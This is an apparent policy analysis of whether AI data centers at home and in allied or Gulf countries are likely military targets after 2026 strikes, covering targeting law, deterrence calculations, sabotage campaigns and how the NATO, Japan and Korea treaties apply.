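Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to the 2026 strikes. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not by themselves make its buildings targets, because the particular building must serve the military or be expected to. A data center that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that stores park rangers' personnel records would not. When in doubt, an attacker must treat the building as civilian.

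Iran said it aimed to identify the sites' role in supporting its enemies. That aim fails the test, because an attacker has to establish a building's role before striking it. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data inside the United States or on American bases, so the sites were unlikely to store it. They were more likely to run military AI that needed quick answers. Responsible Statecraft states as fact that the struck facilities hosted American intelligence applications, but neither Just Security nor UNIDIR found any public evidence of this.

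Lawyers call a building with both military and civilian uses a dual-use object. If two of a data center's 100 rows of servers process drone footage and the other 98 serve banks and hospitals, the prevailing view is that the whole building is a military objective. The attacker must still obey the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

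Governments and lawyers disagree about whether destroying the 98 civilian rows counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel think it does not, because nobody can bomb the two military rows without wrecking the rest. Under their approach, an attacker would have to weigh injuries to staff, damage to neighboring buildings and harm such as a hospital losing its records and being unable to treat patients, but not the loss of the civilian servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count those servers too. It would also expect the attacker to consider a cyber operation that disabled only the military ones.

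On either view, a customer who can't open a banking app suffers only inconvenience unless the failure leads to physical harm. Many of the effects that people in the Gulf noticed most in March 2026 might therefore carry little legal weight.

Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, arguing that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes and that even proof of military use might not have made them lawful, because a drone cannot hit military servers while sparing civilian ones. They think the American and Israeli strikes on at least two Tehran data centers also risked being indiscriminate, but they lack the facts to judge. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls Iran's designation of 18 technology companies as targets "legally arguable". Just Security's approach of judging each building by what it does seems sounder than a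 verdict on a whole company.

That question is unusually hard to answer for a data center because a cloud company can move military work in or out of a building without any visible change. The Intercept (2026) compares server farms to factories that build bombs and warplanes, but those factories do military work every day.

The American view of dual-use targets also makes it easier for an enemy to justify attacking American data centers abroad. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write that the United States played a critical role in expanding attacks on such targets, an expansion that most accounts trace to its 1991 strikes on Iraq's electricity network and bridges. If an enemy attacked a shared data center in the Gulf, Washington would struggle to condemn the attack on grounds that it rejects when choosing its own targets.

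Countries at war must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. Moffet and Travers think this requires governments to keep military computing in physically separate data centers. South Korea, for example, has a dedicated defense data center. Just Security lists separation as one of several possible measures, alongside isolating military machines or at least keeping them away from banking and health records.

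Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls it a liability for military and commercial users to share a data center once the facility contributes meaningfully to military activity. Separating them would give the host a stronger legal claim that its commercial sites are off limits to attack. It would also make those sites less important to the Pentagon, which would weaken one reason for Washington to defend them.

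### What the 2026 war can and cannot show

Iran first hit Amazon's buildings the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The war is therefore better evidence about entrapment, the danger of being dragged into an ally's war, than about whether American data centers discourage unprovoked attacks. Responsible Statecraft reports that Gulf governments had lobbied Washington against the war and that nobody consulted them before it began.

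The strikes rule out the strongest version of the shield argument, because American property did not restrain a government that was already under American attack. Iran's October warning on Press TV fits the magnet argument better, because it tied the danger to further American attacks. The risk to the hosts depended on American policy toward Iran, over which they had little influence.

It is much harder to establish whether the sites deterred Iran before the war. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and Iran did not bomb either until 2026. Iran may have feared an American response or had no reason to attack. A better test would be a peacetime crisis in which a rival wanted to strike the host for its own reasons and knew the strike would hit an American site.

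Hosts could try to reduce the risk of entrapment by demanding a say in how the patron uses computers on their territory. Responsible Statecraft argues that they should at least know whether American forces are using commercial sites for targeting, and that Washington should consult them first. In the late 1950s, Britain had a second key to the American Thor missiles it hosted. The published terms of the Gulf AI deals give the hosts no comparable control over military work in their data centers.

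## Would a rival strike allied data centers instead of American ones?

Iran struck Amazon's data centers when the United States was already bombing Iran. A rival at peace with the United States would weigh an attack differently. If China wanted to slow American AI without starting a major war, it might attack a data center in an allied country, expecting an American president to be less willing to fight over a building abroad than over one in Indiana. American AI would then be more vulnerable at its foreign sites than at home.

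### Why a foreign site may be the easier target

The worry that a rival would strike allied data centers instead of American ones follows from the Cold War condition for deterrence, q × D > G, under which a rival holds back if the damage it expects from a response (q × D) exceeds its gain from attacking (G).

Suppose that destroying a large AI cluster is worth 10 to the rival wherever the cluster is, and that an American response would do 100 of damage to the rival. The rival puts the chance of a response at 90 percent if the cluster is in the United States and 8 percent if it is abroad. It expects 90 of damage from striking the American cluster, so it does not strike there. It expects 8 from striking the foreign cluster, which leaves a net gain of 2, so it strikes. If it had put the chance of a response abroad at 11 percent, it would not have struck either one.

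If the operator can move the foreign site's work to spare machines elsewhere within hours, the rival can still wreck expensive equipment, but the strike slows American AI much less and the rival's gain falls to 3. Its expected damage is still 8, so the strike leaves it 5 worse off, even though Washington has made no new promise and the rival's opinion of American resolve has not changed.

The 90 percent figure for American soil is itself an assumption. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects, and the leaders ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Without such a strategy, a rival has to guess how Washington would react even to an attack at home.

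### How much would a strike abroad slow American AI?

A strike abroad would probably gain a rival less than the example supposes, because sites outside the United States and China hold only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute. Total capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so losing all of that share would set it back about two months. Losing half of all compute, which would require attacks on American soil, would set it back about seven months.

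This calculation assumes that companies keep building at the same speed, though chip shortages or frightened investors might slow them. It also treats all compute as interchangeable, but a company training its next model in the destroyed cluster could lose far more than two months.

A rival might also want to hurt economies and care little about frontier research. *The Compute Coalition* compares countries that host AI data centers to the oil exporters of OPEC, and argues that taking even a single-digit share of world supply offline would probably do real harm. If so, a modest foreign site could be worth attacking, especially if nearby customers had nowhere else to go.

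### Which work makes a site worth striking?

Training a leading model requires a huge number of chips to work on a single job. Operators save copies of the unfinished model, so a company with a copy elsewhere would not have to start again if its cluster were destroyed. It would still need another cluster of similar size, and few companies can afford to leave one idle. A rival would therefore still gain a lot by destroying a large training cluster.

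Inference is easier than training to spread across sites, because each request is a small, separate job and many sites can run copies of the same finished model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that a data center's chips are busy about 70 percent of the time. At that rate, if one of ten equal sites were destroyed, the other nine could absorb its work by running at about 78 percent, and the network could in principle lose three sites without turning customers away. Real networks have less spare capacity, because customers in one region tend to be busy at the same hours and because the 70 percent is an average over years that include periods of near-full use.

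*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) points out that cloud providers eased the Gulf outages of March 2026 by moving work out of the region. It recommends that governments spread their computing across many places and keep the ability to shift it, since a single data center remains a fixed target however well a country defends it. Herzinger handles defense policy in Asia for Microsoft, which sells this kind of service, and says so. The experience in the Gulf still supports the argument, though customers without copies abroad lost data permanently.

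In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company, and stopped work at two of them, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). If the six were equal in size and 70 percent busy, the three undamaged ones could handle only about 71 percent of the work. Yandex had not restored its services by October 12. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper report that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, and that the industry expected higher prices because computing capacity was short. An enemy gains more from each strike on a country with little access to spare capacity.

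Companies increasingly use finished models to help develop the next ones. This research is inference, but it serves the same purpose as training, and Brookings groups it with training when describing the sites that pose the greatest strategic risk. An operator could move it more easily than a training run, but only by taking machines from customers or other research. It is uncertain how much AI work will be easy to move. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, and an analysis by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear.

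Spare sites do less to protect model weights and may increase the risk of theft, because every region that runs the model needs a copy and a rival has to steal only one. If a thief had a 2 percent chance each year of succeeding at each site, independent of the others, a company with ten sites would face about an 18 percent chance of losing the weights within a year. According to Lawfare, tampering with equipment is possible anywhere but "much easier overseas", away from American oversight. A company could limit this risk by keeping its most capable models at a few well-guarded sites and serving distant customers with less capable ones, though those customers would notice the difference.

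### Where analysts would put the work

Brookings asks which assets and workloads belong in which countries, and on what terms, in an August 2026 paper that opens a nine-month project. The paper leaves judgments about particular countries for later, but it describes several risks of building abroad, including long-term dependency. Data centers are expensive and slow to move, so a host country could gain leverage over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares this to Taiwan, where the United States came to depend on chip factories because manufacturing there was efficient. It doubts that AI will become as concentrated as chipmaking, but it thinks Washington might have to make new commitments to defend large training clusters if they gathered abroad.

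In the worked example, such a commitment would have to raise the rival's estimate of the chance of a response from 8 percent to above 10 percent. That increase is small, but the commitment could draw the United States into the host's wars. Keeping the largest training clusters at home, or maintaining spare capacity, reduces the rival's gain from a strike without creating that risk. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's physical safety, which is another reason not to rely on promises alone.

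*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while helping American companies supply less powerful computing to the rest of the world. Egan suggests Australia and Britain as hosts if American electricity runs short. The model is Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian desert that the American and Australian governments set up by treaty in 1966 and still staff together. Egan's main reason is that frontier training may produce dangerous capabilities, which only trusted allies could manage securely. A jointly run site would also help with the weak-link problem, because a rival would probably expect a stronger American reaction to an attack on a government facility with American staff than to one on a company's building. Egan calls Australia safe from most physical threats, but that seems too optimistic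 after 2026, when long-range weapons reached data centers in several countries.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want American compute spread across a coalition of democracies, including Canada, Australia and northern Europe. They warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf, where they say data centers will become "tempting military targets". They argue that the United States, having spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing home from one geopolitical hotspot, should not move its next critical technology to another. They add that a network of facilities is more resilient than any single point of failure. Resilience is a small part of their case, which rests more on political values, electricity and capital. They do not estimate how much protection a wider spread would provide.

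They estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They also estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. At the same rate, choosing Germany over the UAE would cost more than $900 million in delay alone.

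In one estimate, a short war in the Gulf would leave the return on an Emirati data center only about 1.7 percent lower than on an American one. In a prolonged war, with a year's delay and higher construction and insurance costs, it would be 7.8 percent lower. These figures include the company's losses but not the harm to the United States if a rival sets back American AI research. A company that weighs only its own returns may therefore build in more dangerous places than Washington would choose.

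### Attacks short of open war

A great power could attack data centers without bombing them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of how states might compete over AI, predicts that rivals will treat clusters of data centers as targets, much as Cold War planners did airfields and missile silos. Besides missiles, it mentions cyberattacks, interference with supply chains, and propaganda that feeds local anger about data centers and the power and water projects they need. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that the non-missile methods leave less evidence of who acted.

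Europe has already faced many deniable attacks. The intelligence firm Dragonfly counted 194 incidents potentially linked to Russia in the first eight months of 2026, 62 percent more than a year earlier (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). More than a third involved stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, some of which may have crossed the border by accident. The rest include arson at defense companies in Poland, Estonia, France and Slovakia, and explosions at arms plants in Bulgaria and Italy.

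Russia seems to have made these attacks harder to trace. Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. Local criminals and people recruited online now carry out most of them. Finland and Bulgaria have each had 24 incidents since the start of 2022 and made no arrests. Since June 2026, half of the suspected sabotage has hit defense-industrial or military sites, compared with fewer than one in ten before. A European data center that ran military AI would fit that pattern, though none of the incidents Cole describes involved one.

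Hackers can do physical damage too. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of attacks that burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires at water facilities, factories and food companies in the West. In the fall of 2026, attackers disabled refrigeration at 700 French supermarkets. YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026) reports that France blamed Iran, while Poland and Norway blamed Russia-linked actors in the same wave of sabotage. Cattler (2026), in *Supermarket Attacks*, urged European governments to coordinate a response without waiting for proof that Russia was responsible. Following that advice would make retaliation more likely, but it would risk punishing the wrong country.

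A rival can also put pressure on the host, as Iran did with its October warning about data centers in the Gulf. A quieter method would be to persuade or frighten the host into using its own laws against a data center's operator. Brookings points out that governments may have legal powers to make companies hand over data or change how a site operates. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes how a state's jurisdiction covers conduct on its territory even when the operator is foreign.

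Propaganda against data centers, on the other hand, might work better in Virginia than in Abu Dhabi. Most Americans already oppose building AI data centers in their area, and some counties have halted construction, while Gulf governments can override local opposition. If a rival only wants to slow American AI, encouraging Americans to block new sites could achieve more than damaging a site abroad, with little risk of retaliation.

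### Is American soil any safer?

The weak-link argument is strongest for an open attack, where the attacker is known. A covert attack lowers the chance of a response everywhere, because Washington may never learn who was responsible. If it identifies the attacker one time in ten, the chance of a response falls from 90 to 9 percent for attacks in the United States and from 8 to 0.8 percent for attacks abroad. With D still at 100, an attack is worthwhile for the rival whenever its gain exceeds the figure in the table.

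| Kind of attack | Site in the United States | Site abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 90 | 8 |
| Covert attack, traced one time in ten | 9 | 0.8 |

A rival that would gain 10 from a covert attack would now have reason to attack in either Indiana or Abu Dhabi. Covert attacks usually do less damage than missiles, though, so the gain may be smaller. If it were 2, the rival would still spare the American site and attack the foreign one. Backup elsewhere protected the foreign site from an open strike by reducing the rival's gain to 3, but that still exceeds the expected loss of 0.8 from a covert attack. Spare capacity therefore limits the harm from sabotage but may not deter it.

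American data centers are vulnerable too. In October 2025 an accidental fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia caused more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banks, logistics and government operations, according to FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). The outage showed how much depends on a few buildings there. Defense.info argues that the vulnerability exposed in the Gulf exists "at greater concentration, on American soil", a few miles from the Pentagon. Moving some of the work done there to allied countries could make American computing as a whole harder to disable, even if each foreign building were easier to attack.

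Owning nuclear weapons does not make a country's own data centers immune to open attack either. Besides the Yandex sites, Ukrainian drones hit a data center of the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). The five sites were in five Russian regions. Payments, navigation and cloud services kept failing, and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the strikes derailed AI research. The disruption spread to other countries where Yandex operates, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

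Ukraine had much less to fear from retaliation than China would. Russia had already been bombing it for more than four years, and Kyiv called its attacks a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The attacks show that being on home soil gives data centers little protection once a war is under way, but they are weaker evidence of whether a country at peace would strike a nuclear power's territory.

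### Would a strike divide the allies or unite them?

A rival that attacked an ally's data center would also have to consider how other countries would react. In the worked example, the rival has a net gain of only 2 from striking the foreign site. If it also expected a small but certain loss, such as sanctions that set it back by 3, the attack would leave it worse off, whatever it thought of American resolve.

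China would have something to lose by striking allied data centers. Egan notes that the Netherlands and Japan make equipment and materials that advanced chip factories need, and that their cooperation with American export controls limits what China can produce. An attack on a Japanese data center would probably end any hope of Japan loosening those controls. Russia has less to lose because it is already under heavy sanctions.

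Iran's attacks in 2026 brought the Gulf states and the United States together in a joint declaration, but Gulf governments soon complained about the peace terms. Russia's covert campaign in Europe is a better test of covert pressure, and its results are mixed. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, told Cole that the campaign aims to deter European support for Ukraine. Dragonfly's most likely scenario for 2027, at 40 percent, is persistent low-level sabotage that raises insurance and security costs without leading to direct military escalation. It gives a 25 percent chance that Europe responds with measures such as cyberattacks on Russia and the seizure of ships that evade sanctions.

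A rival reading that forecast would see a fair chance of some response to sabotage but little sign of a military one. It could also expect the allies to argue about what had happened. NATO has never defined when sabotage amounts to an armed attack, and Wilkinson thinks this uncertainty affects its members as much as Russia.

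## Would an attack on a data center in Europe or Japan trigger an alliance treaty?

If a missile hit a data center in Germany or Japan, that country's defense treaty with the United States would almost certainly apply. These treaties cover territory, so nobody would have to prove that the building was valuable or that its owner was American. But each ally chooses its own response, and the allies have not settled how the treaties apply to arson, hacking and other attacks that a rival can deny.

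### What the treaties promise

In Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), NATO members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Article 6 limits this to the members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, and their islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, as well as their forces, ships and aircraft in the area. The treaty would not cover a data center in Hawaii, although Hawaii is an American state.

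Article 5's loose wording was a compromise. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), the Europeans wanted the United States to send its forces automatically if anyone attacked them, but the United States refused to promise that. A US president could therefore answer a strike on a German data center with intelligence, interceptors or sanctions and still claim to have kept the treaty.

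The duty to help arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and asks for help or agrees to it. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, describes the allies as voting on whether an event qualifies. NATO, however, says there is no set procedure and that allies judge in good faith, individually or together. Under NATO's account, one skeptical government could block a joint declaration but could not stop the others from helping.

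NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. The allies declared the next day that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed on October 2 that it had, after hearing what investigators had found. They then tightened security at American facilities on their soil and sent seven radar planes to help patrol American skies. So Article 5 can lead to fairly modest help. Confirmation took three weeks even though few people doubted that the attack was foreign. A fire at a data center could take much longer to explain, and Article 5 does not cover purely domestic violence, such as arson by local opponents of the site.

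Article V of the US–Japan *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) applies to an armed attack on either country "in the territories under the administration of Japan". Each government declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. The obligation falls mostly on the United States, because the article does not require Japan to respond to an attack on US territory such as Virginia.

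Calling an attack an Article V attack also affects how the United States can use its bases in Japan. In notes the two governments exchanged when they signed the treaty, Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before using the bases for combat, except in operations under Article V. American aircraft could therefore respond from Japanese bases without consulting Tokyo first if an enemy bombed a data center in Osaka, but not if it bombed an American data center in the Gulf.

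Article III of South Korea's 1953 treaty uses similar language but covers attacks in the Pacific area on territory that either country controls. These promises are also harder to withdraw than those to the Gulf states, most of which a president can probably drop alone. The Senate approved the treaties, and any party must give a year's notice to leave.

### Which AI sites the treaties cover

Allied countries have many AI sites, running or planned. The examples below were chosen to show how ownership and coverage can diverge.

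| Site | Who is behind it | American commitment |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer, Jülich, Germany (running since 2025) | European and German public bodies | NATO, Article 5 |
| Narvik, Norway (announced in 2025 at 230 megawatts) | Nscale, a British firm, and Aker, a Norwegian one, with OpenAI as the intended customer | NATO, Article 5 |
| Fouju, near Paris (planned for up to 1.4 gigawatts) | The French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX | NATO, Article 5 |
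| Sakai, near Osaka, Japan (planned, in a former television-screen factory) | SoftBank | US–Japan treaty, Article V |
| Ulsan, South Korea (planned at about 100 megawatts) | SK Group and Amazon | US–South Korea treaty, Article III |
| Cloud data centers around Dublin, Ireland (running) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | None |
| Amazon's Bahrain region (offline since April 2026) | Amazon | A promise to consult |

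Ireland is not in NATO, but data centers use more than a fifth of its electricity, and many of the largest belong to American companies. If someone attacked these data centers, the European Union's mutual assistance clause would oblige other EU members to help. The United States would have no treaty duty to help, even though it has more property at stake there than most of those members.

As written, the treaties protect an ally's university computing cluster as fully as a gigawatt data center campus, but a U.S. president might not care equally about both.

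### How cyberattacks entered the treaties

The treaties predate computer networks, so allies have extended them through joint statements. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO leaders declared cyber defense part of collective defense and said they would decide case by case when a cyberattack triggers Article 5. In 2016 they added that hybrid attacks, which mix sabotage, hacking and other hostile acts short of open war, could also trigger it.

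The allies next changed the text in June 2021, when they recognized that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) called "cumulative" the most important change. Knocking one data center offline for a day would probably not meet the threshold, but doing the same to a dozen sites over a winter now might.

In the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019), American and Japanese ministers affirmed that a cyberattack could in some circumstances be an armed attack under Article V of the U.S.-Japan Security Treaty, and that they would decide case by case after close consultation. The Japan Times (2019) called it the first such guarantee in any American bilateral alliance, though the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, lists a similar agreement between the United States and Australia from 2011.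 Both can be right if the Australian pact, which originally included New Zealand, is counted as more than bilateral.

The pledge gives Japan's networks less than full protection. In the same statement, the ministers emphasized "as a matter of priority" that each country is responsible for protecting its own networks and critical infrastructure. The South China Morning Post gave Self-Defense Forces facilities as an example of what the pledge might cover. A commercial AI cluster is a less certain case because it is further removed from the military.

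South Korea's position is vaguer. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the two countries might invoke Article III over a cyber or space attack that clearly threatened the alliance, according to Protos' *US and South Korea defense pact extends to cyberwarfare, outer space*. CSIS's *Mutual Defense in Cyberspace* reports that the two presidents declared in 2023 that the treaty applies to cyberspace. But President Yoon told reporters only that they had agreed on "getting the ball rolling" on discussions, according to The Record. Garcia (2026), of the Korea Economic Institute of America, focuses on more ordinary measures, such as persuading private firms to invest in security and training more specialists.

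None of these statements defines how much damage would be enough to trigger a treaty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study by international lawyers, concludes that a cyberattack can be an armed attack if it kills people or destroys property on the scale a weapon would. The lawyers were divided on attacks that cause severe disruption but no physical damage. If hackers shut off a data center's cooling and ruined thousands of chips, the host country would have a reasonable case for invoking a treaty. If they only took the site offline, the case would be doubtful. If they copied a model's weights, there would be hardly any case, because governments generally treat theft of secrets as espionage. The theft could still matter more than the ruined chips to the country that paid for the model.

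### How allies respond below the threshold

Allies can respond to an attack in many ways without declaring it an armed attack. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Allied jets shot some down, and Poland requested consultations under Article 4, as any ally can when it feels threatened. Two days later NATO began an operation to strengthen its eastern air defenses. A year later, NATO fighters shot down a drone over Lithuania, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). So allied pilots could defend a data center from a drone without anyone invoking Article 5.

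Physical sabotage has led to police work and diplomacy. After an explosion in November 2025 damaged a Polish railway line used to supply Ukraine, Poland blamed Russian intelligence, closed the last Russian consulate in the country and ordered up to 10,000 soldiers to help guard infrastructure, but it did not invoke Article 5.

The location of an attack can complicate the response. On Christmas Day 2024 a tanker, the *Eagle S*, damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia and several data cables, apparently by dragging its anchor. Finland boarded the ship and NATO started patrols in the Baltic, but a Helsinki court later dismissed the criminal case because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters. Data centers depend on such cables, so a rival could disrupt one without attacking allied territory by cutting its cables in international waters. NATO now has a network of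 governments and cable operators for undersea infrastructure, which met in Rostock in October 2026 (NATO, 2026).

Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania, a NATO member, is the closest thing to a test of Article 5 in cyberspace. The attack disrupted the government's online services. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it, so its allies did not have to decide whether it applied. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Tehran, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

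Some Europeans think this restraint invites more attacks, as Euronews reported in September in *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026). *War Without End* (Greene, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) warns that Europe is letting Russia's "shadow war" set the terms of escalation. Allies discussed a tougher response in September, including Article 5, but did not reach a consensus. On December 1 a senior NATO official told journalists anonymously that the Kremlin had decided to escalate its hybrid operations, and that these could become grounds for Article 5 if they crossed a critical line (BlackSeaNews, 2026).

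Allies can respond more firmly without invoking Article 5. In the earlier example of a covert attack, which the victim traces one time in ten, the rival attacked because it gained 2 and expected to lose only 0.8. If allies instead agreed on a milder package of sanctions, expulsions and ship seizures, the rival might face a loss of 25 and think they would impose it 90 percent of the time once they traced an attack. Its expected loss would then be 0.1 × 0.9 × 25, or 2.25, which is more than it would gain, so it would hold back. A moderate response can therefore deter better than a severe one if the rival thinks it is more likely. Getting 32 governments to agree on the package in advance would be difficult.

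NATO has so far worked more on prevention. It is drawing on private companies and military capabilities to stop sabotage, according to a Politico report summarized by Diena.lt (2026). At a conference in November, officials and industry leaders discussed how to maintain the digital services that collective defense depends on (NATO, 2026).

### Does it matter who owns the building?

Legally, the nationality of a data center's owner matters little on allied soil. The Chinese company Alibaba runs data centers in Frankfurt and Tokyo. If Iran bombed the one in Frankfurt, it would be attacking Germany, and Germany could call on the United States for help. Emirati investment in the Fouju campus in France would not weaken France's claim to the same help. But Amazon's American ownership does not bring its Bahrain sites under an alliance treaty.

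American ownership alone probably does not turn an attack abroad into an attack on the United States either. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2003, in a case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States had justified the strikes partly by citing an attack on an American-owned tanker. The court ruled that, whatever its ownership, the tanker was not flying the American flag, so the attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. A data center has no flag, but the analogy suggests that the safest legal basis for defending one is a request for help from the host country, which NATO also requires. A host that feared escalation could decline to ask.

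Ownership matters more for evidence. A government trying to prove an armed attack needs the logs, footage and damaged machines, which are held by the company running the site. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim to have destroyed its infrastructure in Bahrain in July 2026. That is a natural choice for a business, but it would slow down an alliance trying to establish the facts.

It is also hard to tell whether an attack on a foreign-owned data center is aimed at the host country or the owner's. A commentary in Asia Times (2026) suggests that Iran may have hit Amazon's sites to punish the UAE for its American ties, whether or not American forces used them. Iran's later target list of 18 technology companies, and the damage to an Oracle data center in Dubai that the Modern War Institute at West Point describes, suggest that the owners were the target. A rival can also aim at both countries,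 since one drone can hurt both.

In July 2021 the United States, Britain and Canada blamed China for a hacking campaign against Microsoft Exchange, an American company's email system. The campaign had compromised organizations around the world. NATO expressed solidarity with the victims and "acknowledged" those national statements, but it did not itself accuse China (NATO).

### Harding's proposal

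Emily Harding, who directs the technology and national security program at the think tank CSIS, wants US protection to depend on who owns the asset. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* (2026), published three weeks into the Iran war, Harding argues that companies can move their data but not their buildings, and have no air defenses of their own. Harding therefore wants Washington to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. Harding would not name the companies, so that the protection is broad but the government keeps its discretion, and would respond to the first test of the policy "with decisive force".

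Harding also proposes that the government give companies faster access to intelligence and act as a backup insurer if private policies exclude acts of war. These measures carry little risk of war, although cheap insurance might encourage companies to build in more dangerous places.

The promise would help most where no treaty applies, as in the Gulf and Ireland, because it might deter a rival that now doubts the United States would act.

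Keeping the promise believable would be hard, mainly because the rival would choose the first test. It could attack a leased warehouse or a small sales office, or use hackers instead of drones. Responding with "decisive force" would then look absurd, but doing nothing would show the rival that the president will not always keep the promise. Vagueness about which companies are covered would give the president an excuse not to respond, but each use of that excuse would make a response less believable for the most important sites.

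The proposal also sets no threshold of harm. Taken literally, it would have counted the Exchange hacking as an attack on the United States by a nuclear power. NATO and Japan have avoided this problem by referring to "certain circumstances" and deciding each case separately.

Allies might also be uncomfortable with the rule. An American pledge of decisive force would cover an Amazon building in Poland, while the Polish hospital next door would have only Article 5, under which each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary". The pledge would not cover SoftBank's site in Sakai, so a rival that took it seriously could strike there instead. And if Washington bombed a country in response to an attack on a building in Germany, Berlin might be entrapped in a war it had not asked for.

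Washington also takes a legal risk when it identifies its technology companies more closely with the state, because an enemy can then more easily present them as part of the American war effort, as Iran did. The German antimilitarist research group IMI reads the proposal as a call for the American military to protect the industry's sites worldwide (IMI's *Tech*, 2026), and a less hostile reader could reach the same conclusion.

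### A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI

Gekker and colleagues describe a more cautious national deterrence strategy with two parts. A detailed and mostly classified policy would guide officials on how to respond to theft of model weights, sabotage, tampering with supplies or pressure on staff. A shorter, deliberately less specific public statement would let rivals know that such acts have consequences, such as sanctions. Gekker and colleagues recommend principles to keep responses proportionate and warn against a rigid public list matching each act to a penalty.

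An agreed internal policy avoids some of the weaknesses of Harding's rule. It lets a government respond to a small attack with a small penalty, so a rival can't discredit the whole promise by first attacking a minor target such as a warehouse. It also covers the theft of model weights, which the alliance treaties barely address. According to the paper, American agencies usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove publicly. A strategy would have to settle in advance how far the government will act when it knows who is responsible but can't make its case in public.

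The paper acknowledges that a public list of strategically vital AI sites would also be a list of targets. The risk is greater for sites abroad, where a rival already expects a weaker response, and it is a good reason not to name individual sites.

The strategy is a long way from existing. No office in Washington is responsible for producing one, and the State Department, Treasury, Commerce Department, Pentagon and intelligence agencies would all have to agree. The experts ranked it first for importance but did not place it among their ten most cost-effective projects. It also concerns American systems, infrastructure and intellectual property. The section on deterrence does not discuss Japanese- or German-owned clusters, and it does not treat American sites on allied soil separately.

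Washington and its allies could clarify how their existing treaties apply to AI data centers without making a new guarantee. In 2019, American and Japanese ministers reconfirmed that Article V of their security treaty applies to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They made this clear to Beijing without specifying what American forces would do there. A similar statement could confirm that a destructive cyberattack or a sabotage campaign against AI data centers may qualify as an armed attack. It would remove some of the doubt about such attacks, where doubt is greatest, but would add nothing for missile strikes, which the treaty plainly covers. The statement would not need to list companies, and the host country would still have a say.

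### What China offers countries that host its data centers

China has only one mutual defense treaty, signed with North Korea in 1961. On paper, it is firmer than NATO's Article 5 because it requires each side to give military help "immediately" if the other is attacked. But North Korea has no known large AI data center, and the countries that host Chinese cloud companies, such as Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, have no such treaty with China. Chinese leaders present this lack of treaties as a matter of principle, saying they prefer partnerships to military blocs.

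China has occasionally made vaguer commitments. In 2013 it promised Ukraine unspecified security assurances if another country attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia made nuclear threats during its invasion in 2022, and China did nothing visible to honor the promise.

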